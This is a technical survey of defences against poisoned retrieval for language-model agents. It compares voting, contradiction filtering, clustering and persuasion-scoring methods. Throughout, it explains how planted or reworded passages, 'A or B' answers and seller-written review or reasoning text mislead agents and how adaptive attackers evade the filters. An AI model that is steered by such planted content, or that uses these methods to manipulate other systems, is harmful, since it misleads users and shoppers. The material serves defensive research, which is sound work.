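An attacker could write infinitely many passages, but their effect on the keyword counts is limited. Some honest keywords have high enough counts to be kept whatever the attacker does, and others are too rare to be kept even with k′ extra votes. The attacker controls only whether the keywords in between are kept. The calculation checks every combination of these keywords, and treats the question as uncertified if there are more than 15 of them.

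With one planted passage in ten, the certificate covered 38% of 100 questions about recent news, using the small model Mistral-7B. On clean passages, the model answered 71% correctly with RobustRAG and 69% without it. Under an attack modelled on PoisonedRAG, it answered 72% correctly with RobustRAG, which reduced the share of all questions that received the attacker's answer from 80% to 15%. So for about a third of the questions, RobustRAG withstood this attack, but there was no proof that it would withstand a stronger one. The certificate covered far more of the multiple-choice questions (71%).

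The calculation requires the correct answer, so it can be used to rate a system on a test set but not to check whether an answer is safe in live use. It also assumes that planted passages displace only the lowest-ranked honest ones. When the attacker could replace any passage, the certified share fell from 38% to 28%. A biased ranking program can replace every passage at once, so no certificate of this kind covers a seller's selection of five favourable reviews.

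### Five passages and a vote

For a plain majority vote, Xiang and colleagues' guarantee holds if the leading answer among the honest passages is ahead of the next by more than the number of planted passages. Suppose an agent asks how long a vacuum cleaner's battery warranty lasts. The correct answer is two years, an outdated page gives one year, and the seller wants the agent to answer five.

| Planted passages | Answers from the honest passages | Lead among honest answers | Vote for two years against five |
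|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two years from all four | 4 | 4–1, safe |
| 1 | Two years from one, "I don't know" from three | 1 | 1–1, not safe |
| 2 | Two years from all three | 3 | 3–2, safe |
| 2 | Two years from two, one year from the outdated page | 1 | 2–2, not safe |
| 3 | Two years from both | 2 | 2–3, lost |

One planted passage can therefore be enough when most honest passages are irrelevant, but two can fail when the honest passages agree. In the fourth row, an attacker who would accept any wrong answer can do better by making both planted passages support the outdated page, so that "one year" wins by three votes to two.

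Real search results often resemble the second row more than the first. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) retrieved web passages for three sets of questions and found the correct answer, word for word, in only 26%, 31% and 19% of them on average. The true shares are probably higher, since other passages may have given the answer in different words. But if two or three passages in ten contain the answer, an attacker may need only two or three planted ones to match them, so "fewer than half" is a misleading description of what the vote can tolerate. When three of five passages are planted and agree with each other, the condition fails outright for both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. The next section covers how they performed in that case.

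### Contradictions between passages

Shen and colleagues also have the model answer from each passage alone, but they use the answers to decide which passages to keep. They discard passages that lead to "I don't know", then use a small classifier to estimate whether each pair of remaining answers is contradictory. Next, they find the largest set of passages in which the classifier flags no pair of answers as contradictory, known in graph theory as a maximum independent set. The model reads these passages together and writes the final answer.

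When two sets are equally large, the program prefers the one with better-ranked passages. Suppose the passages at ranks 1 and 4 lead to "two years", those at ranks 2 and 3 lead to "five years", and the fifth is irrelevant. The program keeps {1, 4} because it contains the top-ranked passage. The program checks every possible set, but 20 passages have only about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

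If the classifier makes no mistakes and honest passages never contradict one another, this method keeps exactly the honest passages whenever they are in the majority. This is because the honest passages form one large set without conflicts, and any conflict-free set that includes a planted passage must exclude them all. For a classifier that makes mistakes, Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a planted passage shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. In their simulations, the method withstood about 3 planted passages out of 10, or 7 out of 20.

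The proof assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but an attacker can make them correlated. Shen and colleagues wrote a planted passage that made the model answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false. The classifier rarely detected a conflict between "A or B" and "A", so the same wording could avoid conflict with all the honest answers at once. In a version of the defence for 50 passages, with the planted one ranked first, this raised the share of questions for which the planted passage survived the filter from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often picked A. However, the attack was mild, since it supplied the correct answer along with the false one.

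The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions, with ten passages and a hidden instruction in one of them.

| Defence | Clean passages | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well on clean input as a system with no defence, and it also did well on longer answers. An LLM judge gave its short biographies 80.1 out of 100, compared with 81.0 for no defence and 61.2 for RobustRAG.

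These questions have one correct answer. On a disputed question, honest passages contradict each other, and the filter can make the feed more one-sided. If an agent asks whether a vacuum cleaner is worth buying and receives five favourable and five unfavourable reviews, the filter may keep only the five that agree with the top-ranked review. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a future version could detect rival sets of passages and summarise each set.

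### If the attacker reaches first place

With ten passages, rank only breaks ties. A planted passage ranked first still loses to two honest passages that agree, but it wins if only one honest passage has an answer.

The version for 50 passages depends much more on rank. It draws 20 samples of two passages each, has the model answer from each sample, and applies the contradiction test to the 20 answers. Each passage is 10% less likely to enter a sample than the one above it, so the top passage gets about 10% of the draws and the last gets about 0.06%.

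A planted passage ended up in the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it was at rank 1, 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. At rank 50, the main protection is that the model almost never reads the passage, since 40 draws would include it for only about 2% of questions. A good, honest passage at rank 50 would be just as unlikely to be read.

Shen and colleagues defend their use of rank by arguing that search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. Their caution seems justified, at least for product searches, where Luo and Chen found user-written pages most common at rank 1. Shen and colleagues' experiments also give little reason to trust a high rank, because a model had re-sorted the search snippets by relevance to the question. An attacker can imitate relevance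 by copying the question into the passage, as Zou and colleagues did in PoisonedRAG.

### Finding the odd passage out

RobustRAG leaves the feed unchanged and protects the agent when combining the answers. ReliabilityRAG removes passages, but only after the model has read each one. Two methods from 2026 compare the passages' numerical representations before the model answers anything, so they are fully feed-level defences.

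*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set as a point in space and finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of them. The three passages in the set at the centre are treated as trustworthy. The model receives a weighted average of their representations instead of their text.

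The guarantee requires that more than half of the sets contain no planted passage. With K passages, ε of them planted, and sets of size n, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one planted passage in eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. With two, only 20 are, and the guarantee no longer applies. This is much stricter than an honest majority of passages, and larger sets make it stricter still, since each is more likely to include a planted passage. Tan and colleagues' main results are for a "20%" poisoning rate, which they round down to one passage in eight.

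PRA-RAG's proof assumes that clean sets of passages cluster together and that sets with planted passages lie outside the cluster. It limits only how far an attack can move the averaged representation. In one typical setting the limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, and it is unclear how much a shift of that size could change the answer. In tests on Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 46% to 1% on one set of questions, while RobustRAG cut it to 9%. But RobustRAG answered slightly more of the questions correctly (66% compared with 62%). With four planted passages in 20, which is just outside PRA-RAG's guarantee, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time.

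*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes a separate language model's representation of the question. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the passages' shared subject, from each one and finds the point with the smallest total distance to the results. A minority of unusual passages cannot move this point far. RAGSentinel discards the passages furthest from this point and gives the answering model at most half of those retrieved.

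Its guarantee requires an honest majority, honest passages that cluster together, and a gap between every planted passage and every honest one. A developer can't check for that gap in live use without already knowing which passages are planted. With one planted passage in ten, attack success was between 3% and 11% across three models and three sets of questions. When four or more were planted, attack success exceeded accuracy. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the separate model, and attack success rose only slightly. However, the model they used by default is publicly available, so a real attacker could query it.

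Quan and colleagues describe the accuracy on clean passages as competitive. That is fair for Mistral-7B but generous for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 71%, 76% to 61% and 86% to 72% on the three sets. The method assumes that an unusual passage is a bad one, so it can discard the only genuine passage with up-to-date information.

### Model calls, and questions that need two passages

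RobustRAG makes ten short model calls and a final one, while an ordinary system makes a single long call. Xiang and colleagues found that responses took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as without a defence, because each short call handles just one passage. Quan and colleagues measured a larger slowdown, from 0.49 to 3.15 seconds per question, compared with 0.99 seconds for RAGSentinel. These times depend heavily on the hardware and on how many calls run at once. PRA-RAG avoids the repeated calls but has to compare sets of passages, which took about 68 seconds per question with 16 passages. This fell to about 11 seconds when Tan and colleagues compared only 200 sets chosen at random. An agent that searches 20 times during a task incurs the delay with each search.

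Separate reading has a more basic weakness when the answer is spread across passages. Suppose an agent wants to know which country the vacuum cleaner's battery supplier is based in. One passage names the supplier, and another gives the address of its headquarters. A model that reads either passage alone answers "I don't know", and both RobustRAG and the ten-passage version of ReliabilityRAG ignore such replies.

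Larger groups help only if the two passages land in the same group. If the passages are at random ranks among ten, this happens one time in nine with groups of two and four times in nine with groups of five. But with groups of five there are only two groups, so one planted passage corrupts half of the answers.

Quan and colleagues' results on HotpotQA, whose questions are designed to need more than one passage, fit this explanation. RobustRAG lowered accuracy on clean passages by 16 to 21 percentage points there, depending on the model, compared with 6 to 11 points on ordinary search questions. The exact size of the loss is doubtful, because RobustRAG with Llama scored lower on clean passages (55%) than under attack (64% to 68%). Tan and colleagues found an 11-point loss on HotpotQA with one model and a two-point gain with another.

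Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts and applying RobustRAG to each. The agent would first ask who supplies the battery, then where that company is based. Each part would need enough honest passages that agree, and if the agent got the first answer wrong, it would look up the headquarters of the wrong company.

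## Diversity, duplicate removal and cluster removal against agreeing passages

Voting fails when agreeing planted passages outnumber agreeing honest ones. A defender can instead treat agreement as a possible sign of an attack, since three passages with the same claim may all come from one attacker. A program could then prefer passages that differ, keep only one of the three, or remove the whole group. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared defences of each kind and introduced CoordGuard, which removes the group.

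### How three passages fill a top five

Three planted passages would make up about 0.0001% of the collection on which Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, but 60% of the top five results if all three were retrieved. Because the retriever ranks passages by closeness to the question, millions of genuine pages about other subjects give no protection. Protection depends on how many genuine passages closely match the question, and there may be only two or three.

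Li and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with known answers. For each question, they added three short passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. At least one reached the top five in 94.1% of 4,000 trials. All three did in 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the retrieved passages.

These rates are high partly because the researchers put the planted passages straight into a shortlist that a keyword search had already drawn from the collection. When the search had to find the passages in the full collection, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of trials, and all three did in only 19.9%. These lower figures better indicate what an outsider could achieve by posting pages on the web.

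Planted passages could mislead an undefended model, Qwen2.5-7B, even when they were a minority. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept the question and the honest passages fixed and varied only the number of planted ones. The attacker's answer appeared in 6.4% of responses with no planted passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three, so the first passage accounted for most of the increase. In this test, a majority matters mainly for defences that count answers. Dahal and Xiong found that extra passages had a larger effect, but they used PoisonedRAG's passages and tested up to five.

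Unless stated otherwise, the attack success rates below cover only trials in which at least one planted passage reached the top five. An attack succeeds if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, so a response that gives both the attacker's answer and the correct one counts as both a successful attack and a correct response. Even a perfect filter would not reduce the attack success rate to zero. In one run, the researchers used their knowledge of which passages were planted to remove exactly those, and 6.8% of responses still contained the attacker's answer.

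### Choosing passages that differ

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein published in 1998, is a standard way to make search results more varied. It builds the feed one passage at a time, and at each step it takes the passage d with the highest score:

score(d) = λ × relevance(d) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity of d to any passage already chosen)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the program ranks by relevance alone, and lower values penalise repetition more.

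Suppose an agent asks how long the vacuum cleaner's battery warranty lasts, and has room for three of five passages. Passages A, B and C are planted and give the warranty as five years, while D and E are honest and give it as two. In this invented example, any two planted passages have a similarity of 0.80, the two honest ones 0.75, and a planted and an honest one 0.70. Passage A has the highest relevance, so it always goes in first. The table shows the scores that decide the second and third places.

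| Passage | Relevance | Second place, λ = 0.7 | Third place, λ = 0.7 | Second place, λ = 0.5 | Third place, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planted | 0.90 | Already in | Already in | Already in | Already in |
| B, planted | 0.88 | 0.376 | Already in | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| C, planted | 0.86 | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| D, honest | 0.80 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.050 | Already in |
| E, honest | 0.78 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.040 | 0.015 |

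With a weight of 0.7, the agent receives all three planted passages. With 0.5, honest passage D takes second place, but B takes third, so two of the three passages are still planted. Once D is in the feed, E loses points for resembling it, because MMR penalises honest agreement in the same way as planted agreement.

The weight would have to fall below one third for both honest passages to be selected, and relevance would then count for very little. At a weight of 0.3, a page about boat batteries with a relevance of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.25 to everything else would score −0.085 for second place, well ahead of D at −0.25.

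In Li and colleagues' tests, MMR barely reduced attack success, from 57.6% with no defence to between 54% and 57%, and it lowered clean accuracy from 32.8% to 30.7%. A better weight between relevance and diversity would probably not have helped, because the most relevant passage always enters the feed. An attacker can make a planted passage very relevant, and one such passage is usually enough for the attack to succeed.

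### The same claim in other words

Duplicate removal keeps one passage from each set of nearly identical passages. It did no better than MMR against the attack. Clean accuracy was 32.8%, the same as without a defence, so the program probably found few duplicates to remove.

One way to find duplicates is to divide the number of different words that two passages share by the number that appear in either. "The battery is covered for five years" and "Buyers can claim a free replacement cell until the fifth anniversary of purchase" support the same answer, but they share only one word out of 19, an overlap of about 0.05, so a program that looks for copied text would not match them.

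Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared groups of six near-identical planted passages with groups of six differently worded ones. A filter that required an overlap of at least 0.60 flagged all the groups of copies and none of the reworded groups. It missed the reworded groups partly because the benchmark excludes any that share too much wording, but an attacker can exclude those too.

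Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrievers use to represent meaning, catches more rewording. It also catches honest passages on the same subject.

| Similarity required | Groups of copies caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting may be a worse compromise than it looks, because a top five contains ten pairs of passages and the filter can wrongly flag any of them. If the errors were independent, it would flag at least one pair in about 17% of honest feeds at 0.95 and about 72% at 0.90. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent. Losing one of two similar honest passages may also do little harm.

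A more basic limit of duplicate removal is that it keeps one passage from every set of duplicates. Even if it grouped all three planted passages as the same claim, one would remain. In the controlled test, reducing the planted passages from three to one lowered attack success only from 57.8% to 48.4%.

Rewording also made the attack more effective. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages, six of them planted. The model gave the attacker's answer in 22.8% of responses when the planted passages were reworded and 4.0% when they were copies. It may have treated different wording as a sign of independent sources. Copies still did harm that the attack success rate does not measure. Only 16.4% of answers were correct with copies, slightly fewer than the 19.2% with reworded passages. With copies, the model more often declined to answer or gave some third answer.

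### Voting and clustering on the same questions

The table gives the main comparison on Natural Questions. The first row is the model answering from memory, with no passages at all.

| Defence | Correct answers, clean passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Retrieval, no defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| MMR | 30.7% | 54–57% |
| Duplicate removal | 32.8% | 54–57% |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
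| TrustRAG, first stage | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| CoordGuard, only on high scores | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| CoordGuard, always on | 19.2% | 16.7% |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG share a row because they gave the same answer to every question. Li and colleagues asked for answers of a few words and reduced both methods to a plain vote among those answers. The result is a fair test of voting, but not of RobustRAG's keyword counts or ReliabilityRAG's graded judgements of contradiction.

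The vote resisted a single planted passage reasonably well, with an attack success rate of 22.8%, but the rate rose to 51.9% with two planted passages and 59.1% with three. Two planted passages can win the vote when few of the honest answers match. That must have happened often here, since the undefended model answered only a third of the questions correctly even on clean passages. The attacker also had all three passages in the top five in about 56% of the trials that count, which explains the poor overall result. Part of the rise could be due to question difficulty, since harder questions may have let more planted passages in.

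A larger feed makes it harder for an attacker to obtain a majority. In a run with 20 passages, the three planted ones made up at most 15% of the feed. Attack success was 20.5% against the vote, but still 51.7% without a defence. Reading more passages helped only when a program also limited what each could contribute.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that passages written for the same question and answer tend to have similar embeddings. Its first stage splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes one if its embeddings are suspiciously close together. A word-overlap check prevents the removal of a cluster that mixes one planted passage with legitimate ones. In the second stage, the model writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting information and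 chooses the more reliable source.

On Li and colleagues' questions, the second stage lowered clean accuracy by 8.2 points and attack success by only 4.3. This stage relies on the model's own knowledge, so it is weakest when the model most needs retrieval. The model in this test could answer just 15.5% of the questions from memory. Zhou and colleagues had tested the stage under much easier conditions, with a Mistral-Nemo model that answered 57% of HotpotQA questions without any documents. With one planted passage, the first stage alone lowered PoisonedRAG's success from 68% to 54%, and both stages together lowered it to 13%, while clean accuracy stayed at 78%.

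### When the planted group is the best connected

Other defences favour passages that resemble the rest of the feed. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) links similar retrieved passages in a network. It scores them with a version of PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, so that a passage scores highly if it is similar to other high-scoring passages. GRADA retrieves ten passages and keeps the five with the highest scores. A planted passage tends to rank low if it copies the question but has little in common with the genuine passages. To make this more likely, one version of GRADA weakens the links of passages that are very close to the question.

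On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, that version reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 55.7% to 3%. But the feed contained only one planted passage, because the designers argued that clustering would merge repeated ones. Lee and Kim's results show why that assumption is unsafe for reworded passages.

In the warranty example, the method fails because the planted passages are the best connected. Each one's similarities to the other four passages add up to 3.00, compared with 2.85 for an honest passage. With ten candidates, seven of them honest, and the same similarities, a planted passage would total 6.5 and an honest one 6.6. Retrieving extra passages can therefore prevent this failure, provided the extra ones are honest and relevant.

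Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more concerned about discarding good passages. In *SeCon-RAG*, their filter removes a document only if two tests both flag it. One test detects tight clusters, and the other uses a language model to compare the people, things and relations in the document with those in a small set of hand-verified documents. A later step removes passages that conflict with the question, with each other or with the model's own knowledge.

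In a separate run on 977 trials, Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 40.7% for SeCon-RAG, 24.5% to 35.2% for GRADA and 15.3% for CoordGuard. They had simplified SeCon-RAG to a rule that splits the feed into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one, which is often the attacker's when the planted passages agree. The original method does not work this way, so the 40.7% is evidence only against the simplified rule. Their version of GRADA also differed from the original, as it could reward closeness to the question but not penalise it. This version did worse the more weight they gave to closeness.

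### What CoordGuard removes

CoordGuard takes the opposite view of a tight group that closely matches the question, and removes it before the model reads anything.

1. An embedding model encodes the question and the five passages. It need not be the model that the retriever uses.
2. The program measures how similar each pair of passages is, giving more weight to passages close to the question. It rescales the results using their median and their typical distance from it.
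3. It links every pair whose result is above a threshold. Passages connected by links form a component, and a passage without links stays outside.
4. It scores each component on how tightly the passages cluster and how close they are to the question.
5. It removes the component with the highest score, either every time or only when the score is unusually high.

A simple version of the second step multiplies a pair's similarity by the relevance of both passages. In the warranty example, the planted pairs score between 0.61 and 0.63, and the other pairs score between 0.47 and 0.50. The median is 0.49, and half of the pairs lie within about 0.02 of it, so the planted pairs stand out. The program links the three planted passages, A, B and C, and removes them, leaving D and E unlinked.

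The choice of passages matters more than the number removed. On trials where CoordGuard found a component, attack success was 13.8%. It was 46.9% when Li and colleagues removed the same number of passages at random, and 57.1% when they removed the least relevant ones. Removing the passages least like the others eliminated every planted passage in only 17% of attacks, compared with 73% for CoordGuard. RAGSentinel, from the previous section, also assumes that planted passages differ from the rest.

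With CoordGuard always on and the e5 embedding model, attack success fell from 57.6% to 16.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. CoordGuard removed passages from 90% of clean feeds, taking out about half of the five passages on average. Retrieval had raised the model's accuracy by 17.3 points over answering from memory, but only 3.7 of those points remained after filtering. This setting is hard to recommend for questions like these, because turning retrieval off would have lost those 3.7 points but given a slightly lower attack success rate of 13.8%.

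The milder setting first scores a set of clean feeds, then acts only when a new feed scores higher than 80% of them. With Contriever, another embedding model, it had an attack success rate of 33.1% and a clean accuracy of 31.5%. The small loss in clean accuracy could be due to chance. Part of the difference between the two settings comes from the change of embedding model, since CoordGuard had an attack success rate of 21.1% and a clean accuracy of 25.4% when it used Contriever and was always on.

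Many attacks get past the milder setting because the scores of manipulated and clean feeds overlap. Across seven embedding models, a random manipulated feed scored higher than a random clean one 66% to 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. A program using e5 that acted on 10% of clean feeds acted on only 51% of manipulated ones.

If one feed in 100 contains planted passages, keeping CoordGuard always on would prevent about 41 of the attacker's answers per 10,000 feeds but lose about 1,350 correct ones. The milder setting would prevent about 24 and lose about 130. For an agent that reads mostly clean material, the stronger setting would be justified only if giving the attacker's answer did far more harm than losing a correct one.

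Li and colleagues also ran BiRD, a rival filter from 2026. At its strongest setting, BiRD had an attack success rate of 18.2% and a clean accuracy of 22.2%. It stopped slightly fewer attacks than CoordGuard but reduced clean accuracy less. CoordGuard was much better at milder settings. With clean accuracy at about 30%, attacks succeeded 47.9% of the time against BiRD and 27% to 30% of the time against CoordGuard. CoordGuard adds only about 33 milliseconds per question.

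### Honest groups and lone passages

CoordGuard can remove correct passages when they come from the same source. For example, the only two passages that give the correct warranty period might come from the same manual. They discuss the same battery in similar terms and both match the question closely, so CoordGuard may link and remove them, leaving the agent with passages that don't contain the answer. In 80% of the clean questions on which the filter lowered accuracy, the supporting passages all came from a single source and formed the component it removed. Near-copies accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates first would not have solved the problem.

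How much clean accuracy the defence loses depends on how the evidence is spread across sources. On HotpotQA's multi-passage questions, clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, while attack success fell from 73.5% to 30.9%. An agent that answers questions from a single company handbook would lose more accuracy, because all its legitimate evidence comes from one source.

A component must contain at least two passages, so a planted passage with no links is not removed. In the controlled test, the attack success rate against CoordGuard was 21.3% with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three, so an attacker who knew this might do better with only one. The 21.3% rate is still less than half of the 48.4% without a defence, so some lone planted passages were probably linked to genuine passages about the same subject and removed with them.

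CoordGuard also works less well when few honest passages remain. When Li and colleagues planted five passages instead of three, with the top five retrieved, attack success rose from 17.9% to 38.3%. If every retrieved passage is planted, removing the most similar group still leaves planted passages. The same problem arises with five genuine favourable reviews of a vacuum cleaner. CoordGuard might remove the two or three that are most alike, but the agent would then decide from the others, which are also favourable.

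CoordGuard may not detect agreement. In one test, Li and colleagues gave each of the three planted passages a different wrong answer. A component of two or more passages formed in 94.4% of trials, compared with 92.1% when all three supported the same answer. The program responds to passages that are close to the question and to each other, so it might link two reviews that disagree about a battery as readily as two that agree. It is therefore useful against passages aimed at one question, but a poor test of whether a feed is one-sided.

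### Filling the empty places

Removing the attacker's passages does not supply the right answer, and much of CoordGuard's apparent protection came from replacing one wrong answer with another. In the 1,945 trials where the undefended model gave the attacker's answer, the model with CoordGuard always on gave a different wrong answer in 60.8%, the correct answer in 21.0% and the attacker's answer in 12.2%. It declined to answer in the rest.

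The gaps left by removed passages can be filled with passages from further down the ranking. When those replacements were certain to be honest, correct answers in the same trials rose from 21.0% to 40.2%, and the attacker's answers fell to 8.3%. On clean questions where CoordGuard had removed a group, refilling raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9%, compared with 21.9% without any defence.

This was certain because the experiment put the planted passages in the shortlist but not in the collection, so the lower ranks could not contain any. When Li and colleagues refilled from the ranking that did contain them, attack success returned to 45.3%. Keeping one representative passage from each removed group gave 48.8%, for the same reason that duplicate removal fails. When a test deliberately put the removed passages back among the candidates for refilling, attack success reached 75.9%. Like the mixing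 defences, a refill needs a source that the attacker doesn't control.

### Attackers who adjust to the filter

On 100 HotpotQA questions, an attack from *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on average 29% of the time against TrustRAG and 26% against SeCon-RAG, compared with about 2% for the PoisonedRAG attack against either defence.

Li and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested CoordGuard against several adaptive attackers. Simple rewording made the planted passages easier to detect. Against the always-on version, attackers who took CoordGuard's score into account raised their success rate from 18.0% to 21.9%, and those who used less coordinated passages succeeded 29.0% of the time. Versions that act only on very high scores were more vulnerable. With a threshold that only 5% of clean feeds exceed, an adaptive attacker succeeded 50.5% of the time,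 because the filter acted on only 13% of the manipulated feeds.

None of these attackers optimised the passages against the retriever, filter and answering model together. The answering models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. A larger model might resist more of the planted claims by itself. But CoordGuard's losses on clean questions come from removing passages that contain the answer, and a larger model could make up for those losses only when it had learned the answer in training.

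## Filtering items by wording and by writer

CoordGuard looks for passages that resemble one another. Other filters look for manipulative wording in each item, or check who wrote the items and when. Researchers have tested wording filters mainly on product listings. For example, a shopping assistant reads ten vacuum cleaner descriptions before ranking the products, and a seller can include text meant for the assistant in its own description.

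### Three simple filters

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, measured how well added text raises a product's ranking. They took ten products from an Amazon search, added text to the description of the last one, and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 to rank them. Without the added text, the last product never reached the top five.

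Their method, CORE, produces three types of text. Odd strings are jumbles of characters and word fragments that a program optimises against a small open model. Reasoning-style text works through a comparison and concludes that the seller's product is best. Review-style text makes the same case by telling a satisfied buyer's story. A model keeps revising the reasoning and reviews until the product ranks high enough.

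One of the three filters they tried uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a language model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has a perplexity of 4, as if each word were a choice among four equally likely ones. Using GPT-2, an early language model, Jin and colleagues measured average perplexities of about 30 for ordinary listings, 1,500 for odd strings, 70 for reasoning and 32 for reviews. They set their perplexity filter's limit at 50. A second filter looked for 20 words and phrases common in step-by-step reasoning, and a third removed text of more than 4,000 words.

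The table shows how often the promoted product reached the top five in one category, home and kitchen goods. Each range covers the four models.

| Filter | Odd strings | Reasoning-style | Review-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52–60% | 88–94% | 90–95% |
| Perplexity | 0% | 10–13% | 84–90% |
| Fixed phrases | No effect | 32–38% | 69–75% |
| Length | No effect | 49–54% | 76–82% |

Perplexity filtering stopped all the odd strings and most of the reasoning texts, but very few of the reviews, because they read like ordinary writing. Twenty human annotators also missed most of the reviews. They judged 98.5% of the odd strings and 62% of the reasoning texts to be manipulated, but only 18% of the reviews, compared with 12% of unaltered listings.

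These results probably overstate how well the perplexity filter works. The average perplexity of 1,500 for the odd strings suggests that Jin and colleagues scored the added text alone, whereas a shop would have to score the whole listing. Suppose a 20-token string (a token is a word or part of one) with a perplexity of 1,500 follows 280 tokens of ordinary description with a perplexity of 30. The whole listing then has a perplexity of only about 39 and passes the filter. The effect of the length filter is also puzzling. Each round of writing and revision used fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, so the added text alone could hardly have exceeded 4,000 words.

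Jin and colleagues did not report how many honest listings the filters removed. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SCI-Defense* on a new set of CORE texts. They scored perplexity in stretches of ten tokens and took the highest score, so that a long description could not hide a short string. With a limit that flagged about 1% of honest texts, this filter caught 3% of the reasoning and 5% of the reviews. The phrase list caught 89% of the reasoning and 34% of the reviews, but flagged 20% of honest texts because it includes common words such as "first" and "then".

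A limit of 3,437 characters did much better, catching 87% of the reasoning and 80% of the reviews while flagging 1.1% of honest texts. But a seller can evade the limit by writing less. When Yu and colleagues cut the manipulated listings to the length of honest ones, the length check did no better than chance. The shorter texts were less effective, though, reaching the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full versions.

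### Scoring persuasion instead of fluency

SCI-Defense is a filter by Yu and colleagues, who include three of the four designers of CORE. It is based on the idea that even a fluent text written to win a ranking has to argue for its product, while honest listings mostly describe theirs.

An LLM judge reads each listing and gives it five scores from 0 to 1. They cover appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories or reasoning that lead the reader to a verdict. The judge doesn't assess whether a claim is true. A program then combines the five scores s₁ to s₅, using fixed weights wⱼ between 0.15 and 0.25 and the highest single score m:

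S = max( Σ wⱼ sⱼ , 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) )

The second term applies only when m is at least 0.65. The program flags a listing if S reaches 0.55. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's listing scores 0.8 for attacking a rival brand and 0 for everything else. The weighted sum is only 0.16, but the second term is 0.59, so the program flags the listing. If the listing scored 0.7 for the attack instead, the second term would be 0.53 and the listing would pass. A listing that scores 0.5 on all five also passes, so a seller could avoid detection by using a moderate amount of each kind of persuasion.

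Two checks that need less computation run alongside the judge. One applies the ten-token perplexity measure, and the other looks for listings written to seem more relevant than they are, for example by repeating search terms. If the judge or either check flags a listing, the program moves it to the bottom of the finished ranking and records the reason so that the seller can appeal. The ranking model has already read the flagged listing, so any attack it contains on a rival might still lower the rival's place. Removing flagged listings before the ranking would avoid this.

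Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 CORE texts and 5,754 honest ones. It caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the review texts, and flagged 1.2% of the honest ones. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. In a smaller test, paraphrasing every listing or cutting it to 500 characters stopped a similar share of attacks. But these two methods pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

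A false-positive rate of 1.2% is low for one ranking, but in a shop with 100,000 listings, 100 of them manipulated, the filter would flag about 1,200 honest listings while catching about 93 manipulated ones. Detection is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.60 lowered detection to 46% for reasoning and 42% for reviews, because the judge scores in steps of 0.1 and most of the CORE texts it caught had a highest score of 0.8.

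On web pages, SCI-Defense caught only 50% of the manipulative text written as reasoning and 77% of that written as reviews, because arguments for an informative page sound less like a sales pitch. Yu and colleagues also tested SCI-Defense on other types of manipulative text without changing the thresholds.

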